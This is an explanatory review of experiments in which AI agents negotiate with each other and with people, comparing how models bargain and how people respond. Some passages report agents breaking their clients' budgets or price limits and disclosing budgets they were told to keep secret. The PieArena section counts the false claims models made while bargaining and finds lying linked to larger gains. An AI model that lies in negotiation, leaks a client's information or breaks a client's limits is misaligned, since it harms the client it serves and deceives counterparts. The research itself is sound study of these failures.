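Some agents exceeded their clients' budgets or sold below cost. Zhu and colleagues found that the overall rate of over-budget purchases was 11.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, 6.3% for GPT-3.5 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. The rate of sales below cost ranged from 0.3% for o4-mini to 7.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Even o3 and o4-mini, which are skilled bargainers, went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini. All the over-budget purchases were made for clients whose budgets were below the retail price, so the clients with the least money were most at risk.

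Buyers with generous budgets had instructions not to reveal them unless necessary, but many did when the seller asked. The seller then quoted a price close to the budget, even if it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way. Protecting information is therefore part of an agent's skill, and a weak agent can give the other side an information advantage in a negotiation that started out equal.

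Zhu and colleagues also found that the average discount was almost nine percentage points higher for buyers with the lowest budgets than for those with the highest. They conclude that buyers bargain less when they have more to spend. That may be true, but some of the gap is automatic, because a buyer with a low budget can't accept a price near retail.

Later models mostly respect their limits when a profitable deal is possible. The three flagship models that Liang and Xu tested made no money-losing deals. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, each model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of the negotiations where a profitable price existed.

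### Fifteen thousand negotiations at Yale

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported that Yale had studied which of five leading AI models does best when two agents bargain. The article names neither the researchers nor the models. The study is almost certainly the one that Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, released in April, which also covered five models and 15,000 negotiations. All five of its models date from 2025, so the December article doesn't show which current model bargains best.

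The goods came from Craigslist listings and Amazon price histories. Both agents could see an item's past high and low prices, and they had ten rounds to agree. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus against all five opponents.

| Model | Buyer, completed deals | Seller, completed deals | Buyer, failures as zero | Seller, failures as zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
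| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

The gaps are wider in particular pairings. If a camera's seller would accept no less than $60 and its buyer would pay no more than $110, an o3 seller would get about $104 from a Gemini 2.5 Flash buyer but only $94 from another o3 agent. A DeepSeek-V3 seller would get $79 from an o3 buyer. Neither side knew the other's limit in any pairing, so the $25 range in price reflects how well each agent bargained.

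o3's opening price set it apart. As a seller, it asked for 3.04 times its limit on average, compared with 1.97 to 2.14 times for the others. For the camera, that would be $182 instead of $118 to $128. It then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 95.6% of the feasible deals. As a buyer, it conceded the most slowly and closed 98%. People who open ambitiously reach agreement less often, but o3 seems to have avoided this by lowering its price quickly.

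As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, gave up about two-thirds of its remaining room in an average round, more than any other buyer, but had the lowest deal rate, 86.4%. Its share was especially low on the items for which it could pay least (17%, against 30% on the most valuable ones), while o3's share stayed between 44% and 50%. When the surplus is small, an agent that concedes a lot at each step has little room left after a few steps.

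These patterns come from five models, so they can't establish which habit led to higher earnings. Some of o3's advantage may also have come from being better at following the negotiation advice that Bergemann and colleagues put in every prompt. That ability would still matter to a client, but it isn't quite the same as knowing how to bargain.

### Why sellers came out ahead

Sellers took 63% of the surplus on average, and all five models did better selling than buying. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the seller posts a list price first. The rule can't give every seller the same advantage, because the seller took 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 negotiated with itself and 67.7% when o3 did. Any advantage from making the first offer is greatest when the opener asks for a lot.

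The researchers' choice of limits may also favor sellers. They set the seller's limit at 60% to 90% of the item's lowest past price and drew the buyer's from a range that ended slightly above the highest. Suppose a camera has sold for between $100 and $130. The seller's limit would be between $60 and $90, and the buyer's between $40 and $133. If the seller would take as little as $75 and the buyer would pay up to $110, a price of $100, the lowest in the camera's history, gives the seller 71% of the surplus. Two agents that looked up the going rate and settled near it would often produce a "seller's advantage" without any anchoring.

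In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the buyer opened, and prices still stayed close to retail. But both agents had seen the retail price beforehand, so it could have acted as the first offer. Letting the buyer open in half of the Yale negotiations, and hiding the price history in half, would separate the effect of opening first from the effect of knowing past prices.

### Is it the model or the company?

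Liang and Xu found that buyers running on Alibaba's models took far more than those running on OpenAI's, which seems to suggest that who made a model matters more than how capable it is. However, their main experiment had each model bargain against itself, so a model whose buyers take 70% might lose to every buyer when it sells.

When different models negotiate with each other, those from the same company can get very different shares. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share as a buyer was 21 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and o3's share as a seller was 19 points higher than GPT-4.1's. The tournament had at most two models per company, too few to measure a company-wide bargaining style, but these gaps are nearly as large as those across all the models in the table.

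The cleanest evidence that capability matters comes from a smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which compared models of different sizes from the same company and family. They had six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, negotiate with each other and with DeepSeek-R1. Larger models tended to get bigger discounts as buyers and to defend their prices better as sellers.

A model's price is a less reliable guide to how well it negotiates. OpenAI charged the same rate per token for o3 and GPT-4.1, although o3 used more tokens to reason. DeepSeek-V3 cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4.1 and did slightly better as a buyer but worse as a seller. A client choosing an agent would learn more from testing it in the relevant role than from the maker's name or the price list.

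### Teaching a weaker model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to compete with stronger ones. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which they bargained against GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller.

The maximum reward was 2.5 points. An agent could earn up to half a point each for producing readable commands, producing commands that worked, and not contradicting its earlier decisions, for example by accepting a worse offer than one it had refused. The rest of the reward was the agent's share of the surplus, from 0 to 1, which was 0 if there was no deal.

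Bergemann and colleagues report that imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in completed deals, but reinforcement learning then reversed the gain. For the 14B model as a seller, the result is different when failed negotiations count as zero. The table shows its results against GPT-4.1. The share after imitation is an upper bound, because no trained seller took more than 68% in any price range.

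| Qwen3-14B as seller | Deal rate | Share in completed deals | Share with failures as zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | At most 68% | At most 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |

After imitation training, this seller made more on each sale but lost half of its sales, so it earned less overall. Reinforcement learning corrected this. The same pattern held against o3-mini, which neither training stage had used as an opponent.

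The smaller model needed imitation training more. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, Qwen3-8B originally closed 53.5% of feasible deals and took 22.4% of the surplus in those it closed, or 12% of the surplus across all feasible deals. After imitation, it closed more deals and took 40.8% of the surplus in them, raising its overall share to 28%. Reinforcement learning cut its share per closed deal to 20.4%, so its overall share would be lower than after imitation even if it closed every feasible deal.

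The reward also gave a seller no reason to refuse a loss, because selling below its limit and walking away both earned a surplus reward of 0. When no profitable price existed, the untrained 8B seller still made a deal in 4% of negotiations with o3-mini. Imitation reduced that to 0.25%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.5%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising such deals directly and training against more than one opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trained agents did learn to take much more, but also became less honest.

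### Real belongings at Anthropic

Project Deal tested unequal agents on goods that people owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person had a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

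Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. The 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, all came from the run in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the only run in which goods changed hands. The comparison between models comes mainly from two other runs, in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model at the time, and nobody had to honor the deals.

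In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
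| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so a better agent gained a buyer or seller roughly 12% to 13% of the price. Buyers with weaker agents therefore lost about as much as sellers with weaker agents. This differs from Zhu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price to act as a ceiling.

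Anthropic points out that the price estimates have a weakness, because models were assigned to people at random but trading partners were not. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the $2.68 comes from searching rather than haggling. One example suggests that both played a part. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku, the weaker model, listed the same ruby at only $40 before any bargaining began, then let a buyer talk it down to $35.

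### Did anyone notice?

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs without saying which models had produced them. People rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

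Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear. Of 28 people, 17 preferred their Opus results. That could easily happen by chance if nobody could tell the difference, but it is also about what we would expect if one person in five could tell and the rest were guessing. People were also ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and someone might reasonably care more about getting the right lamp than about saving $2.45 on it. Outside an experiment, a client would see only one result, which would make a bad price even harder to recognise.

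Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for that, the difference was about $1 and could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid slightly more than others, which could also be chance. However, people chose their own instructions, and Claude judged afterwards which ones were aggressive. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, where every agent ran on the same model, prompts did affect results. A few words in an interview probably influence an agent much less than a prompt written to win a tournament.

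### Good traders with poor information

Anthropic tested models and instructions more systematically in Project Swap, its later book exchange, by varying both across dozens of reruns of every trading floor. The model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This finding agrees with Project Deal and doesn't depend on which participants asked for a tough agent.

The agents lost more by knowing too little about their own clients than by being outbargained. In 39% of pairs of books, they misjudged which one their client would prefer. Even an agent that bargains well may therefore leave its client worse off when it trades one book for another it thinks the client would prefer. The other agent gains from the error only if it wanted the book it received.

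The same problem arose in Project Deal, where one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed by how accurately the agent had guessed his taste, but a better price would not have made the second snowboard much more useful. A longer interview may therefore help a client more than a stronger model, at least for goods that depend on taste. For a good with a known limit, such as the camera, the client has already given the agent most of what it needs.

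### Hard bargaining and exploitation

An o3 seller that asks $182 for the camera and settles for $104 is bargaining hard. The buyer's client still pays less than the camera is worth to them, and the buyer was free to refuse. Exploitation is a better word for cases where one agent gains because the other fails its own client, by breaking a limit or revealing a secret it was told to keep, or because the other believes a lie.

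By that standard, some of what o3 did to weaker sellers was exploitation in effect. On Bergemann and colleagues' 200 listings with no mutually acceptable price, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. Their averages across all five opponents were 2.3% and 1.9%, so neither sold below its limit to any other buyer. o3 never did so when selling to itself. But o3 couldn't see the sellers' limits, so it may not have detected that it was pushing them into a loss.

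In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers revealed their budgets and then paid more than the retail price. This is a clearer case of exploitation, because the sellers used the disclosed figure to set the price. Haiku's sale of the ruby for $35 was not exploitation by this standard, because the buyer only asked for a discount, as far as the published account shows.

Exploitation of this kind is easy to count, but it accounts for little of the surplus that stronger agents took from weaker ones in the Yale tournament. When a deal could benefit both clients, the stronger agents took their extra share at prices that were nearly always within both clients' limits. A program that checks the price against the client's limit would have stopped GPT-4.1 from selling at a loss, but it would have approved all the deals in which Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3 and kept, on average, 11.6% of the surplus.

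## How people and agents fare against each other

A strong agent can take a large share from a weak one, but people are different opponents. They get angry at low offers, learn from one negotiation to the next, and may treat a machine differently from another person. Shah et al. and Kirshner et al. compared negotiations between agents with negotiations between people. Other researchers have had people bargain with agents directly.

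### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka play ten rounds of a bargaining game. In each round, the opener proposes how to split 100 points with the responder. The responder can refuse and propose another split, and the opener can refuse that and make a final offer. If the responder refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each refusal cuts the value of the opener's points by 40% and the responder's by 60%.

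Both players know all the rules, so the reasoning from the three-offer camera sale gives an exact prediction. The opener can take all 100 points with the final offer, which is worth 60 to the opener one stage earlier, so the responder's counteroffer has to give the opener 60. That leaves the responder with 40, worth 16 at the start, so a rational opener offers 16 and keeps 84.

One group of 26 people played against each other, and two groups of 26 played against GPT-5.4. Participants in the latter two groups knew which model they were facing but not how the researchers had prompted it. The prompt explained the rules, and the agent had no memory of earlier rounds. One of these two groups was told that nobody would receive the agent's earnings. In the other, participants had a 50% chance of being paid what an agent had earned against someone else, so the points they gave the agent could go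 to another person.

| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, whose earnings may go to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average first offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits offered, out of 130 first offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| First offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Person's average earnings as opener | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Person's average earnings as responder | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

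People offered the agent about 3.5 points less than they offered other people, but still far more than 16. When GPT-5.4 made the first offer, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds.

Openers earned about five points more per round against the agent than against people because fewer rounds ended with nothing for either side. This happened in 11 of the 130 rounds between people, and the published counts imply that it never happened when a person opened against GPT-5.4. In completed deals, openers averaged about 56 points against either kind of opponent. They made lower offers to the agent and gained when it accepted, but it refused 15% of those offers, and the delay reduced their earnings.

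GPT-5.4 did not exploit people either. By a rough calculation, it earned 52 to 57 points per round when it made the first offer and nobody received its earnings, about the same as people earned in that role.

The gap between openers and responders can't be attributed to opening alone. Fu and colleagues assigned the roles at random in every round, but the opener was always the more patient player and always made the last offer.

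### Knowing that the opponent is a machine

People were no more willing to refuse a low offer from GPT-5.4 than one from a person. In the last five rounds, they were more willing to accept an offer from the agent, after controlling for the size of the offer and personal characteristics. Participants who had faced the agent also reported less anger and disappointment. In Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments, anger was the main reason people gave for expecting a high first offer to end in an impasse, so an agent that opens high might lose fewer deals than a person who does the same. Fu and colleagues didn't test this, because the agent's opening offer hardly varied.

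When the agent's earnings might go to another participant, people accepted nearly all its low offers, probably because punishing the agent could cost a person money. But they were no more generous when they made the first offer themselves. Commercial agents usually bargain for someone, so customers may resist a shop's agent less if they think of the shopkeeper who will receive the money.

Results from other experiments differ on how people respond to offers from machines. Fu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than comparable ones from humans. Ozkes and colleagues found in 2024 that people made little distinction between human and algorithmic opponents overall. In a 2022 experiment by Erlei and colleagues, many people preferred a human opponent even when that choice cost them money.

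A 2024 study by Shen and Jin, included in the same review, is more directly relevant to first offers. Consumers in imaginary negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less when facing an algorithm than when facing a human, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. If a camera's buyer assumes that an automated seller has calculated the market price, an asking price of $130 may be a stronger anchor than the same figure from a stranger. However, the consumers in the study had no money at stake.

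An agent's negotiating style also affects how people respond to it. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators, in which participants played suppliers and a ChatGPT-based chatbot played the buyer. A competitive chatbot got larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, and finished sooner. But suppliers trusted the competitive chatbot less, were less satisfied with the outcome and were less interested in dealing with it again.

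### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, against students who had just taken a negotiation course at an elite American business school. Many, though not all, were MBA students. The researchers collected 167 sessions involving people, 144 of them between a student and GPT-5, and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents. Each side knew only its own limit and preferences, and the two sides exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds.

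In the simplest case, a student sold a small property to GPT-5, and any deal created a surplus of $200,000. Across 68 completed deals, students kept an average of $79,449, or 39.7%, and GPT-5 took 60.3%. The students' share has a margin of error from 35.5% to 44.2%, so GPT-5's lead is unlikely to be chance. About 8% of sessions failed. Counting those as zero would reduce the shares to roughly 37% for students and 56% for GPT-5.

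It is less certain that GPT-5 is the better bargainer, because the student was always the seller. In the benchmark's other price negotiation, between a homeowner and a contractor, the role alone produced a split of about 62 to 38 between equally skilled models. A similar advantage for property buyers could explain all of GPT-5's lead. Having students play the buyer, or pairs of students negotiate the same sale, would show how much of the lead comes from the role.

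In a job negotiation with GPT-5 over seven issues, students played the recruiter about half the time and the candidate otherwise. Across 40 completed deals, the students averaged 53.8% of the gains and GPT-5 averaged 46.2%. The margin of error for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so the two sides may have been equally good, or the students may have been clearly better.

In all the job negotiations and half of the property sales, GPT-5 privately summarised what the other side seemed to want and planned its next move before each message, with instructions to anchor strategically in early rounds. In the property sales, its average gain was $124,824 with this extra step and $116,279 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The students did the job negotiation as a final assignment, right after a lesson on trading one issue for another. Their better result there could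 come from the lesson, the change of roles or the kind of problem.

The researchers separately measured how well two negotiators of the same kind could increase their joint gains. In a different job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the possible joint gains on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96.0%, compared with 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the private summaries and plans, Claude Opus 4.5 pairs achieved 90.3%, and no model did significantly worse than the students.

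### Bluffing and arithmetic

Zhu, Cui and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with each other and used another language model to count false factual claims. They checked whether each agent could work out its own payoff from the final contract. The table covers seven of the models, without the private summaries and plans.

| Model | False claims per 100 messages, price only | False claims per 100 messages, several issues | Own payoff calculated correctly |
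| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4 | 33.2 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 19.6 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.0 | 47.9 | 94.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.6 | 6.7 | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 | 80.0% |
| Grok 3 | 35.4 | 7.9 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.6 | 30.9 | 5.4% |

Most of these models made more false claims when only the price was at stake, though Gemini 3 Pro was a clear exception. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that price haggling relies on stories the other side can't check, such as a rival quote or an urgent need for cash.

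PieArena's negotiations between different models over several issues offer some evidence that lying helps. An agent that made one more false claim per message than its opponent took about 3 percentage points more of the gains, after accounting for which models were playing. This is a correlation, so something else about those negotiations may explain both the lies and the larger share. It also doesn't show that lying would work on people, who might be better or worse than a model at spotting a false claim.

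Whether an agent calculated its payoff correctly had no detectable link to its share after controlling for the models' identities. Accuracy still matters to clients because an agent that miscalculates a contract's value may not notice that the contract is worse than walking away. GPT-4.1 accepted such contracts in about 3% of its multi-issue deals, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never did.

### Similar earnings, different trades

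*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Everyone knows that a green chip is worth 50 cents. Each player privately values the other colours at anything from 10 cents to $1 a chip. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both can gain by trading blue chips for green. The players take turns in a random order, and each proposes three trades in total.

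The researchers recruited 216 people, then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Bayesian agent, a statistical program built for the purpose. People played only with people, and each kind of agent played only with its own kind. The Bayesian agent tracks which valuations are consistent with the trades other players have accepted or refused, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

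With three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, at 42% to 45% across the versions of the game, and the Bayesian agents did best, at 74% to 80%. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused.

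These figures are group totals, so they can't show who would win in a game between people and agents. A generous proposal helps whoever accepts it, and in these games that was always another copy of the same model. GPT-4o's groups could therefore do as well as people's while an individual GPT-4o agent lost badly to human traders. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may make less generous proposals.

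In *Haggling with a bot* (2026), Chen and Huang had human retailers negotiate wholesale prices and quantities with language-model suppliers in a supply-chain game. Fu and colleagues report that the outcomes mostly resembled those between people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus. In their summary, Fu and colleagues don't say who made the first offer or what each side knew. The suppliers may have done better in that case because the retailer had the harder calculation, as in Liang and Xu's experiment, where most money-losing deals came from buyers who overpaid for stock.

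### Can people exploit an agent?

In the Osaka game, people lowered their first offers by about a point per round, whether they faced GPT-5.4 or another person. GPT-5.4 looks easy to exploit because it was very predictable and kept no memory between rounds, so an opener could test lower and lower offers without affecting its later responses. People facing it were slightly more likely to say they had looked for the lowest offer their opponent would accept, but this difference could be chance.

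The opener could gain only a limited amount by offering the agent less. When the agent refused an offer, its counteroffer gave the opener 58 points on average, worth about 35 after the delay. If the agent were certain to accept 40 points, the opener would keep 60. Offering 35 instead would gain the opener 5 points if the agent accepted and lose about 25 if it refused, so the lower offer would be better on average only if the agent accepted it more than five times in six. Refusing the counteroffer wouldn't help much, because even getting all 100 points in the final stage would be worth only 36.

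The agent turned down a person's first offer in 20 cases where nobody was to receive its earnings, and each time its counteroffer would have left it worse off than accepting. The same was true of all 18 refusals by people in that condition. A person who refuses at a loss may be angry or may want to teach the opponent a lesson, but the agent could not benefit from teaching one because it met each opponent afresh.

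The business students had a harder task because they didn't know GPT-5's limit and had only one negotiation in which to find its weaknesses. A customer who can restart a shop's chatbot fifty times has an advantage over both groups, because each conversation can reveal something about how the agent makes concessions.

### When people send agents instead

People can also differ in how well they instruct an agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained as buyers and sellers, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same market. Results varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though the agents all used the same technology.

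In *Agentic Interactions*, researchers paired each agent with different opponents to see how much its results depended on the person who wrote its instructions. That person often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. The person's gender and personality helped predict the agent's results, even though the agent had no access to that information. Some of these patterns reversed those seen in negotiations between people, so a good human negotiator won't necessarily get good results from an agent. The paper calls the skill of instructing an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency".

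Notes on a talk about the project, also called *Agentic Interactions* (2025), describe the task as buying or selling a car. They describe good prompts as rich sets of instructions and give strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, as an example of a bad prompt. A price limit protects the client from a loss but gives the agent no guidance on getting a better price.

### Who opened and who knew what

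The experiments by Fu and colleagues and by Zhu, Cui and colleagues varied whether the person or the agent went first, but neither varied how much each side knew. The table also includes Qian and colleagues' game, in which people and agents never played each other.

| Experiment | Who met whom | Who went first | What each side knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues | A person and GPT-5.4 | Random, but the opener was also more patient and made the last offer | All the rules and both sides' costs of delay |
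| PieArena, property sale | A student seller and a GPT-5 buyer | Random | Its own limit |
| PieArena, job offer | A student and GPT-5, in either role | Random | Its own preferences and alternative |
| Qian and colleagues | People with people, and agents with copies of themselves | Random order | Its own valuations and the range of the others' |

*Agentic Interactions* varied who wrote the instructions, and its main findings concern those authors, not who opened or who knew more.

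None of these experiments isolates the effect of a first offer between a person and an agent. Zhu, Cui and colleagues balanced who wrote first so that the order wouldn't distort the comparison between GPT-5 and the students, and their averages combine both orders. They did estimate the effect of writing first when models negotiated with each other. In price negotiations, an agent that wrote first got about 8 percentage points less of the surplus than an equally skilled one that wrote second. In negotiations over several issues, the disadvantage was about 3 points, and it disappeared when the agents had the private summaries and plans.

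In Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.1 did far better when it opened. But the opener there had to name a price in its first move and also had the last chance to name one. In PieArena, a buyer's agent that wrote first could say hello and ask for a quote, so it would count as the first speaker even though the seller would make the first offer.
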